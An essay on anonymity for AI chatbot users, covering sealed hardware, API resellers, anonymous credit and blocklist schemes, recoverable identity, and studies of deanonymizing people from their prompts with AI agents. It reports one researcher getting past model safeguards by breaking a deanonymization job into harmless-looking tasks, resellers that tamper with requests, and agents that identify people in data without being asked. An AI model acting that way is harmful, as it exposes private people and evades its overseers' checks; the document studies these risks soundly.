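In all five routes, whoever runs the model can read the question. Sealed hardware can prevent this. The processor keeps the memory encrypted so that even the company operating the machine can't read it, and it signs a statement identifying the software that is running. The patient's device checks the statement and then encrypts her question so that only that software can decrypt it.

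Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses sealed hardware to process requests that are too demanding for a phone. It also sends them through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's IP address from Apple. Meta's 2026 incognito chat also relies on sealed hardware. *PlanetServe* (2025) combines sealed hardware with a network of users who forward one another's requests. The user's software splits a prompt into several slices and sends each along a different path of three users. The computer running the model can rebuild the prompt even if a few slices get lost. For sensitive subjects such as health, the user can choose a sealed machine and connect to it with encryption that the machine's owner can't remove.

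Pham and colleagues object that sealed systems work only with particular models or providers, and that they support fewer features than a proxy. Web search, for example, requires sending a search term out of the sealed machine to a search engine. Liao adds that users have to trust the hardware maker, and that attackers have found ways to extract information from such hardware. Older Intel designs also limited sealed areas to 128 or 256 megabytes, which is another of Liao's objections. PlanetServe runs models on NVIDIA graphics processors that can also be sealed.

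When the model is sealed, the provider's staff can't read the plotter's conversation, so any check for abuse has to run inside the sealed system or on the plotter's device.

A check inside the system can refuse an openly harmful request just as well as before. Recognising a harmful pattern in a dozen harmless-looking questions spread over three weeks is harder, because the system has to remember the earlier ones. It could keep an encrypted record under a pseudonym, but if it deletes everything after each answer, as Apple's system does, it can't detect the pattern.

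The provider would also have to decide whether anything may leave the sealed system. If the check can only refuse requests, nobody can warn the plotter's former partner. If it can send suspicious conversations to human reviewers, it will sometimes send innocent ones. With a million conversations a day and one false alarm per 10,000 conversations, reviewers would read 100 innocent conversations a day. Publishing the code would let outsiders verify when the check sends conversations to reviewers, but it would also help abusers learn what the check looks for.

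A check that runs on the user's own device gives the provider even less control. A malicious user can alter the software unless the device prevents it, and can try different wordings against the check for as long as he likes without anyone noticing.

Liao sees some benefit in the fact that funion doesn't hide the question, because whoever runs the model can monitor content without knowing who wrote it. This is probably the better compromise for a provider worried about misuse, because it can still refuse requests and its staff can study new kinds of abuse. But funion offers little to a patient whose question contains her name, and she would be better off with a sealed system.

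### Resellers as remailers

Many people already send their requests through a middleman for reasons other than privacy. Resellers buy access to models and sell it on, often below the official price or in countries where the provider doesn't offer its service. The provider sees the reseller's account instead of the customer's, so the reseller in effect acts as a remailer. Unlike most remailers in a chain, a reseller can read and change everything that passes through it.

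In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 such services that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose questions that the real models usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong, then compared each service's answers with the official source's. Seven of the ten cheap services gave noticeably different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. In the worst case, a service that advertised Opus 5 got 41 percent right, counting refusals as wrong, while the official model got 100 percent.

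This doesn't prove that the services had substituted a cheaper model, since added instructions or different settings could also change the answers. A normal result doesn't prove that a service is honest, either. When Wu and colleagues simulated replacing a quarter of Astra's answers with those of its smaller relative Luna, their test detected the swap only 4 percent of the time. The difference between the price groups could also be chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of service and model had gained or lost a warning.

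Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more word pieces of input than the official source did for the same request. Wu and colleagues could confirm from the account balance at one of them that customers paid for the extra input. The service may have added hidden instructions to each prompt or simply counted differently, and a customer can't tell which. Four services returned requests to use software tools even though the customer had switched tools off, although none did so in the second round. This could be dangerous in an agent that carries out such requests automatically.

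Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers about code and software setup, but they note that another study of services for agents found malicious edits and misuse of customers' credentials. Their sample left out services that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English website, so it provides little evidence about the most secretive part of the market.

The patient most needs to know whether a reseller keeps her conversations, and this kind of test can't show that. A reseller can return perfect answers and still store every prompt with her payment details. She would then be hidden from the provider but exposed to a company she knows less about. Wu and colleagues mention a possible remedy called AEGIS, which runs the forwarding software in sealed hardware that customers can check before they send anything. A reseller that profits from reading or altering requests would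 have little reason to adopt it.

Attackers also use resold access. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It gave no figure for how many attackers used resellers.

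A provider that detects such an attack can close the reseller's account, but this also cuts off the reseller's other customers. The reseller can continue if it has more accounts. Mazières and Kaashoek wanted to stop abuse of their server, but a reseller that earns money from every request has less reason to, particularly if it is already breaking the provider's rules. However, the reseller may hold payment records and prompts that would help the police more than the nym server's reply block helped the FBI.

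Unlike the plotter's former partner, the targets of these attacks can also defend themselves. The NCSC says that the attacks are easy to detect and that ordinary security measures would prevent nearly all those it has seen. Such measures may be a more dependable defence than cutting off an attacker's reseller, because he can then run an open model on his own computer, where no provider can block him.

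## Limiting, excluding and identifying abusers

A provider that closes a reseller's account punishes all of the reseller's customers. To punish only the abuser, the provider needs a penalty it can attach to an anonymous request. This is easiest when the abuser has spent more than they paid for, because overspending can be proved by arithmetic.

### A deposit that cheats lose

Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed such a penalty in *ZK API Usage Credits* in 2026. Suppose the patient with the lump in her neck pays $100 into a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that holds money and releases it by fixed rules. Her software picks a secret number k and publishes only its hash. With each question, it uses up the next numbered ticket and sends a zero-knowledge proof that the question comes from a depositor with enough money left. The provider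 can't tell which depositor it is.

Her software could try to use one ticket for two questions. To catch this, the protocol makes every request reveal a point on a line,

y = k + a × x,

where x is the hash of the question and the slope a is a hash of the secret and the ticket number. Each ticket therefore has its own line. The request also carries a nullifier, which is a hash of a, so the provider notices when two requests use the same ticket.

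With small numbers, let the secret be 42 and the slope 17, and do all the arithmetic modulo 101. If her first question hashes to 5, then

y = 42 + 17 × 5 = 127 = 26 (mod 101),

and she reveals the point (5, 26). Every possible secret has a slope that fits this point. A secret of 1 with a slope of 5, for instance, also gives 26. (In the real scheme the secret is far too large to guess.) But if she uses the ticket again for a question that hashes to 9, she also reveals (9, 94), and only one line passes through both points:

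a = (94 − 26) ÷ (9 − 5) = 17

k = 26 − 17 × 5 = −59 = 42 (mod 101).

Anyone who knows the secret can claim the deposit. A dropped connection does no harm, because resending the same question only repeats the same point. Restoring a phone from an old backup is riskier, because the software might reuse a ticket number for a new question, and someone who never meant to cheat would lose her deposit.

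This technique comes from *Semaphore RLN, rate limiting nullifier*, which proposed it for systems that could limit how often anonymous users acted but couldn't punish anyone who exceeded the limit. A single provider with one list of spent nullifiers has little need for it, because it can refuse a request that reuses a nullifier, as with Privacy Pass. The technique is more useful when several servers answer requests and can't compare their lists in time.

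A user who cheats can lose their anonymity as well as their money, even if the rule they broke was meant only to limit people. Once the provider has the user's secret, it can calculate the nullifier of every ticket and find all the requests that person ever made. The hash of the secret is also on the blockchain beside the deposit. As a participant in the discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits* points out, a deposit can lead to a name if the money came from an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

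The second part of the proof, that she has enough money left, follows the rule

(i + 1) × Cmax ≤ D + R,

where i is the ticket number, counted from 0, Cmax is the most that a request can cost, D is the deposit and R is the total of her refunds so far. If a request can cost up to $0.50, her $100 covers 200 requests before any refund arrives. If each one actually costs $0.20, she gets $0.30 back every time. Before her nth request she has collected n − 1 refunds, so she can make it as long as

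0.50n ≤ 100 + 0.30(n − 1), or n ≤ 498.5.

She can make 498 requests in all. They cost $99.60, and the remaining $0.40 is too little to cover another request, which might cost $0.50.

Flat prices, the Hugging Face engineer's alternative, would make refunds unnecessary. But someone later replied in the same discussion that they would raise costs about a hundredfold. This person needed a budget of more than $5 to send a request through OpenRouter, although the average request cost about a cent. Nobody knows beforehand how long a model will take to prove a theorem, so refunds are probably worth the trouble for such work.

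Such schemes have to be designed carefully. In a second version of the proposal, the provider adds each refund to an encrypted running total and signs the result, so that users don't have to store every refund separately. An engineer noticed that the provider would see the same encrypted total again with the user's next request. In a short simulation, this was enough to link each user's whole chain of requests. In the current design, users disguise the total each time.

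Other participants found that a user could cheat the provider by asking several questions, deliberately revealing his own secret and claiming the deposit back before the provider had collected its payment. One of them suggested freezing claimed deposits for a while so the provider could object.

One participant also asked why a paying customer needs a cap, since most providers are happy to sell as many requests as someone will pay for. That objection is fair if the provider is worried about overload. A provider worried about fraudulent messages might still want a cap on each person, but a deposit only limits people who run out of money. The chat system in Rate-Limiting Nullifier's *Technical side of RLN* instead uses the same trap to cap messages in each period, although it can also give a higher limit to members who deposit more.

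### Keeping someone out without a name

Someone who pays for every request can still ask for instructions for building a weapon, and a penalty for double-spending doesn't cover this. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if a request breaks the provider's rules. The provider can't keep the deposit, because it would then profit from false accusations. Each time it destroys one, the blockchain records the nullifier of the offending request and, if the provider chooses, a reason or a hash of the evidence, so outsiders can see how often this happens.

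This removes one bad incentive, but the provider loses nothing by destroying a deposit, except perhaps a customer, so it has little financial reason to be careful. The public record may not help much either. Outsiders can't judge from a hash of the prompt whether the prompt broke a rule, and publishing the prompt itself could expose the person who wrote it.

The published protocol also doesn't explain how the contract finds the deposit to destroy. The provider gives the contract a nullifier, which is designed to hide whose deposit it is. A method from older research on anonymous blocklists could solve this. Before every new request, each user proves that she made none of the requests on the list. A user who can't prove this can't continue, and the contract could require the same proof before returning a deposit.

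Nymble, an earlier system, kept people out without any deposit. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2008), in *Nymble*, designed it for websites such as Wikipedia. Vandals had reached these sites through Tor, and administrators who couldn't tell them apart had blocked everyone on the network. Nymble divides the work between two managers:

1. The user connects directly to the pseudonym manager, which sees her network address and gives her a pseudonym for the day. It doesn't learn which site she wants to visit.
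2. She connects to the Nymble manager through Tor, shows the pseudonym and names the site. The manager gives her 288 tickets, one for every five minutes of the day. It doesn't learn her address.
3. She shows the site the ticket for the current five minutes. The site can't tell that two of her tickets belong to the same person.

The manager calculates the tickets from a chain of numbers called seeds:

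seedₜ₊₁ = f(seedₜ), ticketₜ = g(seedₜ).

Both f and g are hash functions, so anyone with a seed can calculate the later seeds and tickets but not the earlier ones. Suppose a user does something objectionable at 10 am and the site complains at 2 pm. The manager gives the site the seed for 2 pm. The site can then recognise and refuse that user's 120 remaining tickets for the day, but it can't find out what else he did in the morning. Users can also check the site's blacklist before showing a ticket, so a blocked user can leave before the site links his visits.

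The block ends at midnight. Tsang and colleagues wanted it to expire because they tied pseudonyms to network addresses, which internet companies reassign to other people. If an AI provider tied pseudonyms to personhood credentials instead, a block could last much longer.

Users have to trust that the two managers don't collude, because together they could trace a ticket to an address. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) removes this weakness by keeping each user's record on her own device. With every request, her software hands the provider a random ticket. If a moderator later decides that the request broke a rule, he posts its ticket on a public board with a penalty, such as a ban or a deduction of three reputation points. Her software has to look for its tickets on the board and apply any penalties it finds. Before each new request, it proves that it has done so recently,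 for example within the past 24 hours, and that her record is still good enough, without showing the provider the record. The provider's server checks a proof in less than 4 milliseconds, and the user's device makes one in less than a second in realistic conditions.

This suits an AI provider better than anything else so far, because reviewers often need time to decide whether a conversation was abusive. It also allows temporary bans and three-strikes rules. However, the user's device has to keep a list of her recent tickets until they expire, and anyone who seizes the device or subpoenas the list can connect her to those requests. Shih and colleagues warn that this may make such systems unsuitable for extremely sensitive uses. Like Nymble, the system also needs another way to stop a banned user from registering again.

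The schemes compare roughly as follows:

| Scheme | What leads to the penalty | What the user loses | What happens to earlier requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage credits, first deposit | Using one ticket twice | The deposit and the secret | The provider can link them all |
| Usage credits, second deposit | The provider's judgement | The second deposit | They should stay unlinkable |
| Nymble | The site's judgement | Access for the rest of the day | They stay unlinkable |
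| zk-promises | A moderator's judgement | Reputation or access | They stay unlinkable |

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, are less hopeful about excluding people. Their April draft describes how websites could admit automated programs, or bots, without learning who runs them. An organisation called an attester vets each bot, which then gets one Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential per site for a given period. The site can cap each bot's use, but they say the system doesn't support deny lists or audits of a bot's behaviour. They conclude that anonymous authentication is incompatible with any control that depends on knowing who the abuser is.

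That is true of their design, which gives the site no way to send a penalty back to whoever made a request. It doesn't rule out deny lists in general, because Nymble and zk-promises can block a person without knowing who he is. But Rescorla and Barnes are right about audits, because neither Nymble nor zk-promises lets a provider see what one person has asked over time until somebody complains. The plotter's harmless-looking questions give nobody a reason to complain. Rescorla and Barnes warn more generally that patterns of misuse become harder to detect. Their draft concerns web bots, has had little security analysis and was due to expire on 10 October 2026, so it is better evidence of what engineers currently think is feasible than of what is possible.

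Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) states that a system can have only two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability, and that no widely deployed system makes the same user both anonymous and accountable. Porcelli notes that Nymble and SyRA, a newer system that gives each person one pseudonym per context, both presuppose a credential behind the pseudonym, but neither explains where a website would get it. A provider that wants to exclude people without identifying them would therefore have to build on research software and find an issuer for the credentials.

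### Proof and judgement

Anyone can confirm that a ticket was spent twice by checking the two points, but there is no such check for whether a prompt is misuse. A nurse and a poisoner may type the same question about the same drug, and the provider has to guess which one sent it. Cryptography can ensure that a penalty reaches the sender, but it can't establish whether the sender deserved it.

Tsang and colleagues found it hard to define a bad Wikipedia edit mathematically, so they wanted sites to be able to block people for any reason, which they called subjective blacklisting. They considered this acceptable because a block in Nymble doesn't expose what the person did before. A wrongly blocked user keeps her privacy but still can't use the site.

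A provider can easily flag more innocent users than abusers. Suppose 1,000 of its 10 million users are abusers, and its detection software catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. The software then flags 900 abusers and about 10,000 innocent users.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abusers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
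| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Only 900 of about 10,900 flagged users, or one in twelve, are abusers. If the software caught every abuser, the share would rise only to one in eleven. If it instead raised a tenth as many false alarms, nearly half of the flagged users would be abusers. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the rate of false alarms is also the limiting factor for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks.

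Human reviewers can greatly reduce the errors. If they confirm 90 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the false ones, 810 abusers and about 100 innocent people remain flagged. But the reviewers will have read the conversations of nearly 10,000 innocent people. The estimate also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, which is doubtful because a question that the software wrongly flags may also look suspicious to a person.

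The provider should therefore choose penalties according to how sure it is. When it's wrong eleven times out of twelve, it can reasonably delay an answer for another check or charge a few extra credits, as with Anonymous Credit Tokens. Destroying a deposit or permanently banning someone needs much stronger evidence, and reporting someone to the police needs even more.

We can't tell from published figures how often providers ban people wrongly. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. Its earlier report lists 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for the previous half-year. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 percent to more than 10 percent, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. Most banned users never appealed. Some surely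 knew they had broken the rules or had opened thousands of accounts automatically, while others may have given up. Anthropic also bans people for signing up from unsupported countries, so many of these accounts may have had nothing to do with harmful prompts.

### Appealing without a name

An appeal normally requires an account. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned user has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. If the patient uses anonymous credits, she has no account, so she needs another way to show that the disputed request was hers.

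She could prove it with the ticket by proving in zero knowledge that she knows the slope a. In Crapis and Buterin's scheme the nullifier is a hash of a, so revealing a would also prove it, but would expose her secret. The provider already has the point (5, 26) from her request, so if she told it that the slope was 17, it could calculate 26 − 17 × 5 to get her secret, 42, and then identify all her other requests. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider could review that one request and write back to a one-time address without learning which others were hers.

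A successful appeal must also be able to undo the penalty. If the provider has already destroyed the user's deposit, it would have to repay her out of its own funds. It would be simpler to freeze the deposit for a few weeks and destroy it only if nobody appeals or the appeal fails. The example program in *zk-promises* has a similar problem. It bans a user by setting her reputation to minus infinity, which no points added later can undo. A large but finite deduction would keep her out just as well and could be reversed.

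A user who appeals a ban may find her explanation harder to keep private than her identity. Suppose the provider blocked her for asking how much of her medicine would be fatal. Her best defence might be her prescription, which has her name on it. She could ask a doctor or a patients' organisation to confirm the facts for her, but they would then know both her name and her question. Some people will accept the ban rather than reveal both to anyone.

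For anonymous users, a ban that expires is more useful than a right to appeal. A person whom Nymble blocks by mistake regains access the next day without having to explain anything. Abusers regain access too, so expiring bans work best for minor offences and weak evidence. A provider could make the first ban short and lengthen it after each repeat offence, and zk-promises could do this without linking the user's requests.

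### Letting several parties recover a name

None of this would have helped the plotter's former partner, because somebody has to find out who he is to warn her or stop him. A scheme can allow this without giving the provider a list of names if several parties must agree before anyone learns a name. Chaum's plan for unmasking defaulters and the proposed lawful use of hidden marks both work this way.

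The line that identifies double-spenders can also divide a key among several parties, a method called Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose every request carries the user's name in encrypted form, and the key is 42. With the slope of 17 from before, the issuer of the credentials gets the point (5, 26), a civil liberties group gets (9, 94) and a court gets (12, 44). Any two of them can recover the key, but one alone learns nothing about it. In practice they would combine their shares to decrypt a single name without reconstructing the key, because anyone who had the key could read every name.

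It matters a good deal how much information the parties who identify abusers can recover. Tsang and colleagues describe two older tools, group signatures and traceable signatures. Group signatures let a manager reveal who made a particular signature, which is enough to find someone who is planning a murder. Traceable signatures let the manager release a value that exposes everything one person has signed. That would also expose years of the person's questions about his health and his marriage, and the same would happen to anyone the parties identified by mistake.

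*Flood Control on the Information Ocean* (Froomkin, 1996), a law article on anonymous communication and digital cash, sets out the case for and against anonymity. Froomkin thinks the strongest moral objection is that anonymity makes it harder for society to redress the legitimate claims of people who have been harmed, since a victim can't sue someone she can't find. The FBI may also have been unable to find the person it was looking for after it subpoenaed the nym server. Recoverable identity answers this objection by allowing an abuser to be identified.

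Some people have also defended traceable pseudonyms on practical grounds. In 2003 the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported pseudonyms that the authorities could trace with a warrant. Grigg (2003), in *Larry Lessig on ending anonymity through "identity escrow"*, agreed that such systems would catch on more easily than untraceable ones, which he didn't think were economically sustainable. Helsingius's experience gives this some support, although his service failed over a court's power to trace people, which a warrant-based system would include from the start.

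On the other side, Froomkin lists people who need anonymity for good reasons. Employees who report wrongdoing may lose their jobs, and critics of a cult or a government may be killed. Others want to ask about sexually transmitted diseases but wouldn't sign their names to the question. Answering them benefits the whole community, because fewer people get infected. The patient's questions are of this kind, and she might not ask them if she thought three strangers could look up her name, even if they never did.

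The people with the power to recover names can also change, or come under pressure. Froomkin recalls that the US Supreme Court stopped a state from forcing a local chapter of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to disclose its members' names, which would have put them in danger. If the state had been able to command two of the three parties in the example, it wouldn't have needed the chapter's list. Placing the parties in different countries makes it harder for one state to command them, but it also delays the recovery of a name when somebody's life is in danger.

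A second argument against recoverable identity is that the worst people will avoid it. Someone replying to Lessig on the mailing list Politech predicted that if governments outlawed anonymity, criminals would break into other people's computers and act under their names, leaving a grandmother with an unprotected wireless network to take the blame. Froomkin similarly argued that if even one well-connected country allows anonymity tools, people everywhere can use them. He was less confident in *From Anonymity to Identification* (Froomkin, 2015), which called the outlook for online anonymity poor because governments wanted surveillance and companies had found that identifying people was profitable. His earlier prediction was about what governments could prevent, and he may have underestimated how much companies would do without being forced.

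In the discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, one participant objected that a company such as OpenAI could never adopt the scheme because of "know your customer" rules, which require certain businesses, chiefly financial ones, to verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. The participant added that people would need such checks whether they liked them or not, because anonymous software agents trading with one another would attract very bad actors. In any case, anyone who used the service for long would reveal their identity through their prompts.

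In the replies, one participant didn't expect the largest companies to adopt the scheme soon, and hoped that smaller providers that advertise privacy would go first. Another suggested in the later discussion that depositors could offer a "proof of innocence", which shows, without revealing which deposit is theirs, that their money doesn't come from any of a list of suspect sources. On prompts, one reply was that hiding who pays is a separate task from hiding what people write, and is worth doing even if the writing can't be hidden. Another was that even if a provider linked 80 percent of someone's requests, the remaining 20 percent might be about something else entirely and would stay anonymous.

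The first two replies deal reasonably well with money laundering. Rules about customers mostly cover who pays, and an exchange or an issuer can check that without learning what the customer asks. But a proof of innocence covers only the money. The plotter probably has an ordinary job and bank account, so his deposit would pass. The reply about the 20 percent is weaker, because the patient may have asked her most sensitive question in the other 80 percent.

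So a provider that wants to be able to stop him needs either recoverable identity or its users' names. Recoverable identity is clearly better if the parties are independent, because the provider can't name anyone by itself. The parties would have to limit themselves to a few grave cases. If they received all 10,900 flagged users from the earlier example, they wouldn't have time to examine each one, and their agreement would become a formality. They should also publish how often they name someone, though this may not be entirely up to them. For example, Anthropic reports only that it received between 0 and 99 US national security demands in 2024, which can include demands for a user's identity.

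Whether the power to identify users is worth having depends on what else an abuser could use. With an ordinary chatbot, the plotter can switch to an open model on his own computer, and those who stay and accept the risk of exposure are mostly people like the patient. The case for identification is stronger for abilities that only a few providers offer, such as advanced help with dangerous biology, because someone who wants those has fewer alternatives and most patients never need them.

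## How pseudonymous users are identified from their prompts

Tokens and relays can hide who pays for a request and where it comes from, but the text stays readable and often reveals who wrote it. A provider can compare anonymous prompts with the past conversations of its registered customers. Anyone else who obtains the prompts, perhaps through a leak or a published dataset, can search the web for a person who matches the details in them.

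### A handful of film ratings

The best-known linkage attack predates chatbots. Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a data analysis contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that someone who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings could usually pick out that subscriber's whole record, even if the dates they had for those ratings were two weeks off and a few of the ratings were wrong. They then used the public Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known people, which revealed those people's apparent political preferences.

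Such limited information is enough to identify someone because most people have rated a few films that hardly anyone else has. If three unrelated films have each been rated by only one subscriber in 200, someone who has rated all three is probably the only one among the 500,000 subscribers to have done so. Prompts also contain uncommon details, such as a rare disease, a small town or an obscure programming tool.

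The Netflix attack required experts to design a matching method. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a similar task with only general instructions. The agents had to find one person among 1,000 Netflix records from a few slightly falsified ratings. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 53 percent, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the original method. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. Anyone can use these agents, although they did not always do better than the experts' method.

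### From a pseudonym to a name in four steps

Film ratings come as neat rows of numbers, while prompts and forum posts are ordinary prose. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an attack that works on prose. In one test they took 987 profiles from LinkedIn, a professional networking site, and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The attack has four steps:

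1. Extract. A language model summarises each account's posts as a short profile, with details such as the person's job, city, education and interests.
2. Search. An embedding model turns each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar numbers. The software picks the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. Reason. A cheap model chooses the likeliest of the 100 or rejects them all, and a stronger model checks its choice.
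4. Calibrate. The stronger model states how confident it is, and the attacker keeps only the matches above a chosen level.

The last step lets the attacker trade recall for precision. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of people with a matching account whom the attacker correctly finds.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
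| --- | --- | --- |
| Netflix attack, adapted to jobs, cities and skills | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99 percent precision, the adapted Netflix attack identifies one of 987 people, while the four steps identify about 445, with only four or five wrong matches. A larger pool of candidate accounts gives users only modest extra protection. When the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68 to 55 percent.

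In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues asked an AI agent with web search to identify each of 338 Hacker News users from a description. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90 percent, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6, which an employer who wants to check on a few employees could afford.

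The people in these tests were unusually easy to find. To check whether a match was correct, the researchers chose users who had linked their Hacker News accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, then used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers. Someone who publishes such a link probably isn't trying to hide and may reveal more in other posts. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that recall may therefore be lower for people who want to stay anonymous.

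They also split individual Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves. This avoids choosing people who had revealed their identities, but two halves of one account are more alike than a person's official and secret accounts. Even so, the attack worked much better on people who had written more. Among people who discussed films in different Reddit communities, recall at 90 percent precision was 3 percent for those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more. When the halves were a year apart and covered all subjects, the attack still matched about a third of users at 99 percent precision.

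### Interviews and chat logs

Conversations with an AI can be more revealing than forum posts, because the AI asks for details. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI had conducted with professionals about their work, after removing some identifying information. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the scientist. Li got past the models' safeguards by breaking the job into harmless-looking tasks.

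Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11, and the team judged nine of those names correct. The team checked the names by hand without knowing the true answers, so the real number could be different. Scientists are also easy to identify because they describe projects that they later publish. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and verified matches for only 43, or 3.4 percent.

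To measure how often identification succeeds, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best of the 15 model set-ups they tested named about 48 percent of these people. Three open models named between 15 and 28 percent without searching the web, so blocking an attacker's web searches wouldn't fully protect people whom models can identify from their training alone. For six of the set-ups, keeping only the answers that the model rated as confident raised precision from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent. But everyone in this test had a public presence online, so the rates are a poor guide to how often the average chatbot user could be identified.

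Ko and colleagues also tested ordinary ChatGPT logs. From 1,916 sessions, they chose 30 conversations that touched on private matters and replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders. An agent with web search received all 30 together and correctly named one person. It first worked out a rough location and workplace, then the person's role and research topic, and finally matched events in the chats to a published career history. The researchers could confirm the name because the logs came from a group of at most 12 people. The agent was not choosing from a list of the 12, so the result is stronger evidence than a correct one-in-twelve guess. But this was a single success, and most of the other conversations narrowed the search only to a broad group. Ko and colleagues say their case studies can't show how often this happens.

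They also found that agents sometimes identify people without being asked. In one test, they gave an agent two small tables of invented people, with one person in both, and asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 77 percent of cases, and GPT-5 in 13 percent. Telling the agents to protect privacy cut these figures to 7 percent and zero, but the agents then completed somewhat fewer tasks. A provider that uses an agent to look for abuse in pseudonymous records would need to include such an instruction, or it might learn users' names without meaning to.

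### Prompts sent through a trusted proxy

A provider doesn't have to search the web to identify a customer if it already has her earlier conversations. Suppose the patient with the lump in her neck used a named account for a year and then switched to a proxy. Pham and colleagues tested whether the provider could recognise someone like her. They assumed that the proxy works as promised and removes names, network addresses and timing clues, and that the provider answers every request properly but tries to work out who wrote it.

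They used two collections of real conversations:

| | WildChat | SWE-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of conversation | General chat with OpenAI's models | Programming with AI agents, mainly Claude Code |
| Users | 25,357 | 146 |
| Conversations | 172,509 | 3,989 |
| Average per user | 7 | 27 |
| Typical length of what the user wrote | 45 words | 58 words |

WildChat doesn't record accounts, so the researchers treated each combination of network address and browser details as one user. In the programming conversations, they removed user names, project names, file paths and web addresses.

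They sorted each collection by date, then used the most recent quarter as the anonymous prompts and the earlier conversations as the provider's named records. This split simulates everyone switching to the proxy on the same day.

The simplest attack uses Google's embedding model to turn each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, then assigns each anonymous conversation to the user who wrote the most similar conversation with a known author. Other versions compare the anonymous conversation with the average of each user's earlier ones, train a classifier to tell users apart, or count the four-character sequences each person tends to use. If no match is convincing enough, the provider makes no guess.

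Pham and colleagues measure success with two rates. The detection rate is the share of known users (those whose named conversations the provider already has) for whom the provider correctly identifies at least one anonymous conversation. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown users for whom the provider wrongly attributes at least one conversation to a known user. Accepting weaker matches raises both rates.

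At a false acceptance rate of 10 percent, the attacks detected about 50 to 75 percent of the programmers and up to about 10 percent of the general chat users. Random guessing detected at most 5 percent of the programmers and 1 percent of the chat users. The programmers' figure is less certain because each test included only about 30 known programmers, so chance alone could move a result of 60 percent by about 17 points in either direction.

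The programmers also had more conversations, and one correct match is enough to count a person as detected. If each conversation independently had a 3 percent chance of identifying its writer, someone with seven conversations would have a 19 percent chance of detection and someone with 27 would have a 56 percent chance. Programmers also tend to return to the same project for weeks, so the software may often be matching the project rather than the person. A match to the project would still identify someone who works on it alone.

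The attacks were less successful on older records, presumably because people move on to new subjects, but they still did much better than guessing. In one case, the software linked two conversations five months apart among more than 40,000 candidates. More records didn't always help, since they also added more people who could be mistaken for one another. A patient who switches to a proxy therefore becomes harder to recognise as her old conversations age, but she can't count on being safe after any particular date.

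### How many of the matches are right

How far the provider should trust a match depends on the two rates and on how many of the proxy's users it already knows. Suppose 10,000 people use a proxy for general chat, and the provider has named records for 1,000 of them. In a second case, 60 programmers use a proxy, and the provider has named records for 30 of them.

| | General chat | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- |
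| Known users | 1,000 | 30 |
| Unknown users | 9,000 | 30 |
| Detection rate | 10% | 60% |
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 10% |
| Known users correctly matched | 100 | 18 |
| Unknown users wrongly matched | 900 | 3 |
| Share of these matches that are right | 10% | 86% |

The example ignores cases in which the provider confuses one known user with another, which would make the results worse for it. Lermen and colleagues give a formula that includes them:

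precision = πD / (πD + πM + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of users who are known, D is the detection rate, M is the rate at which known users get the wrong name, and F is the false acceptance rate. With M set to zero, the chat users give

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.1.

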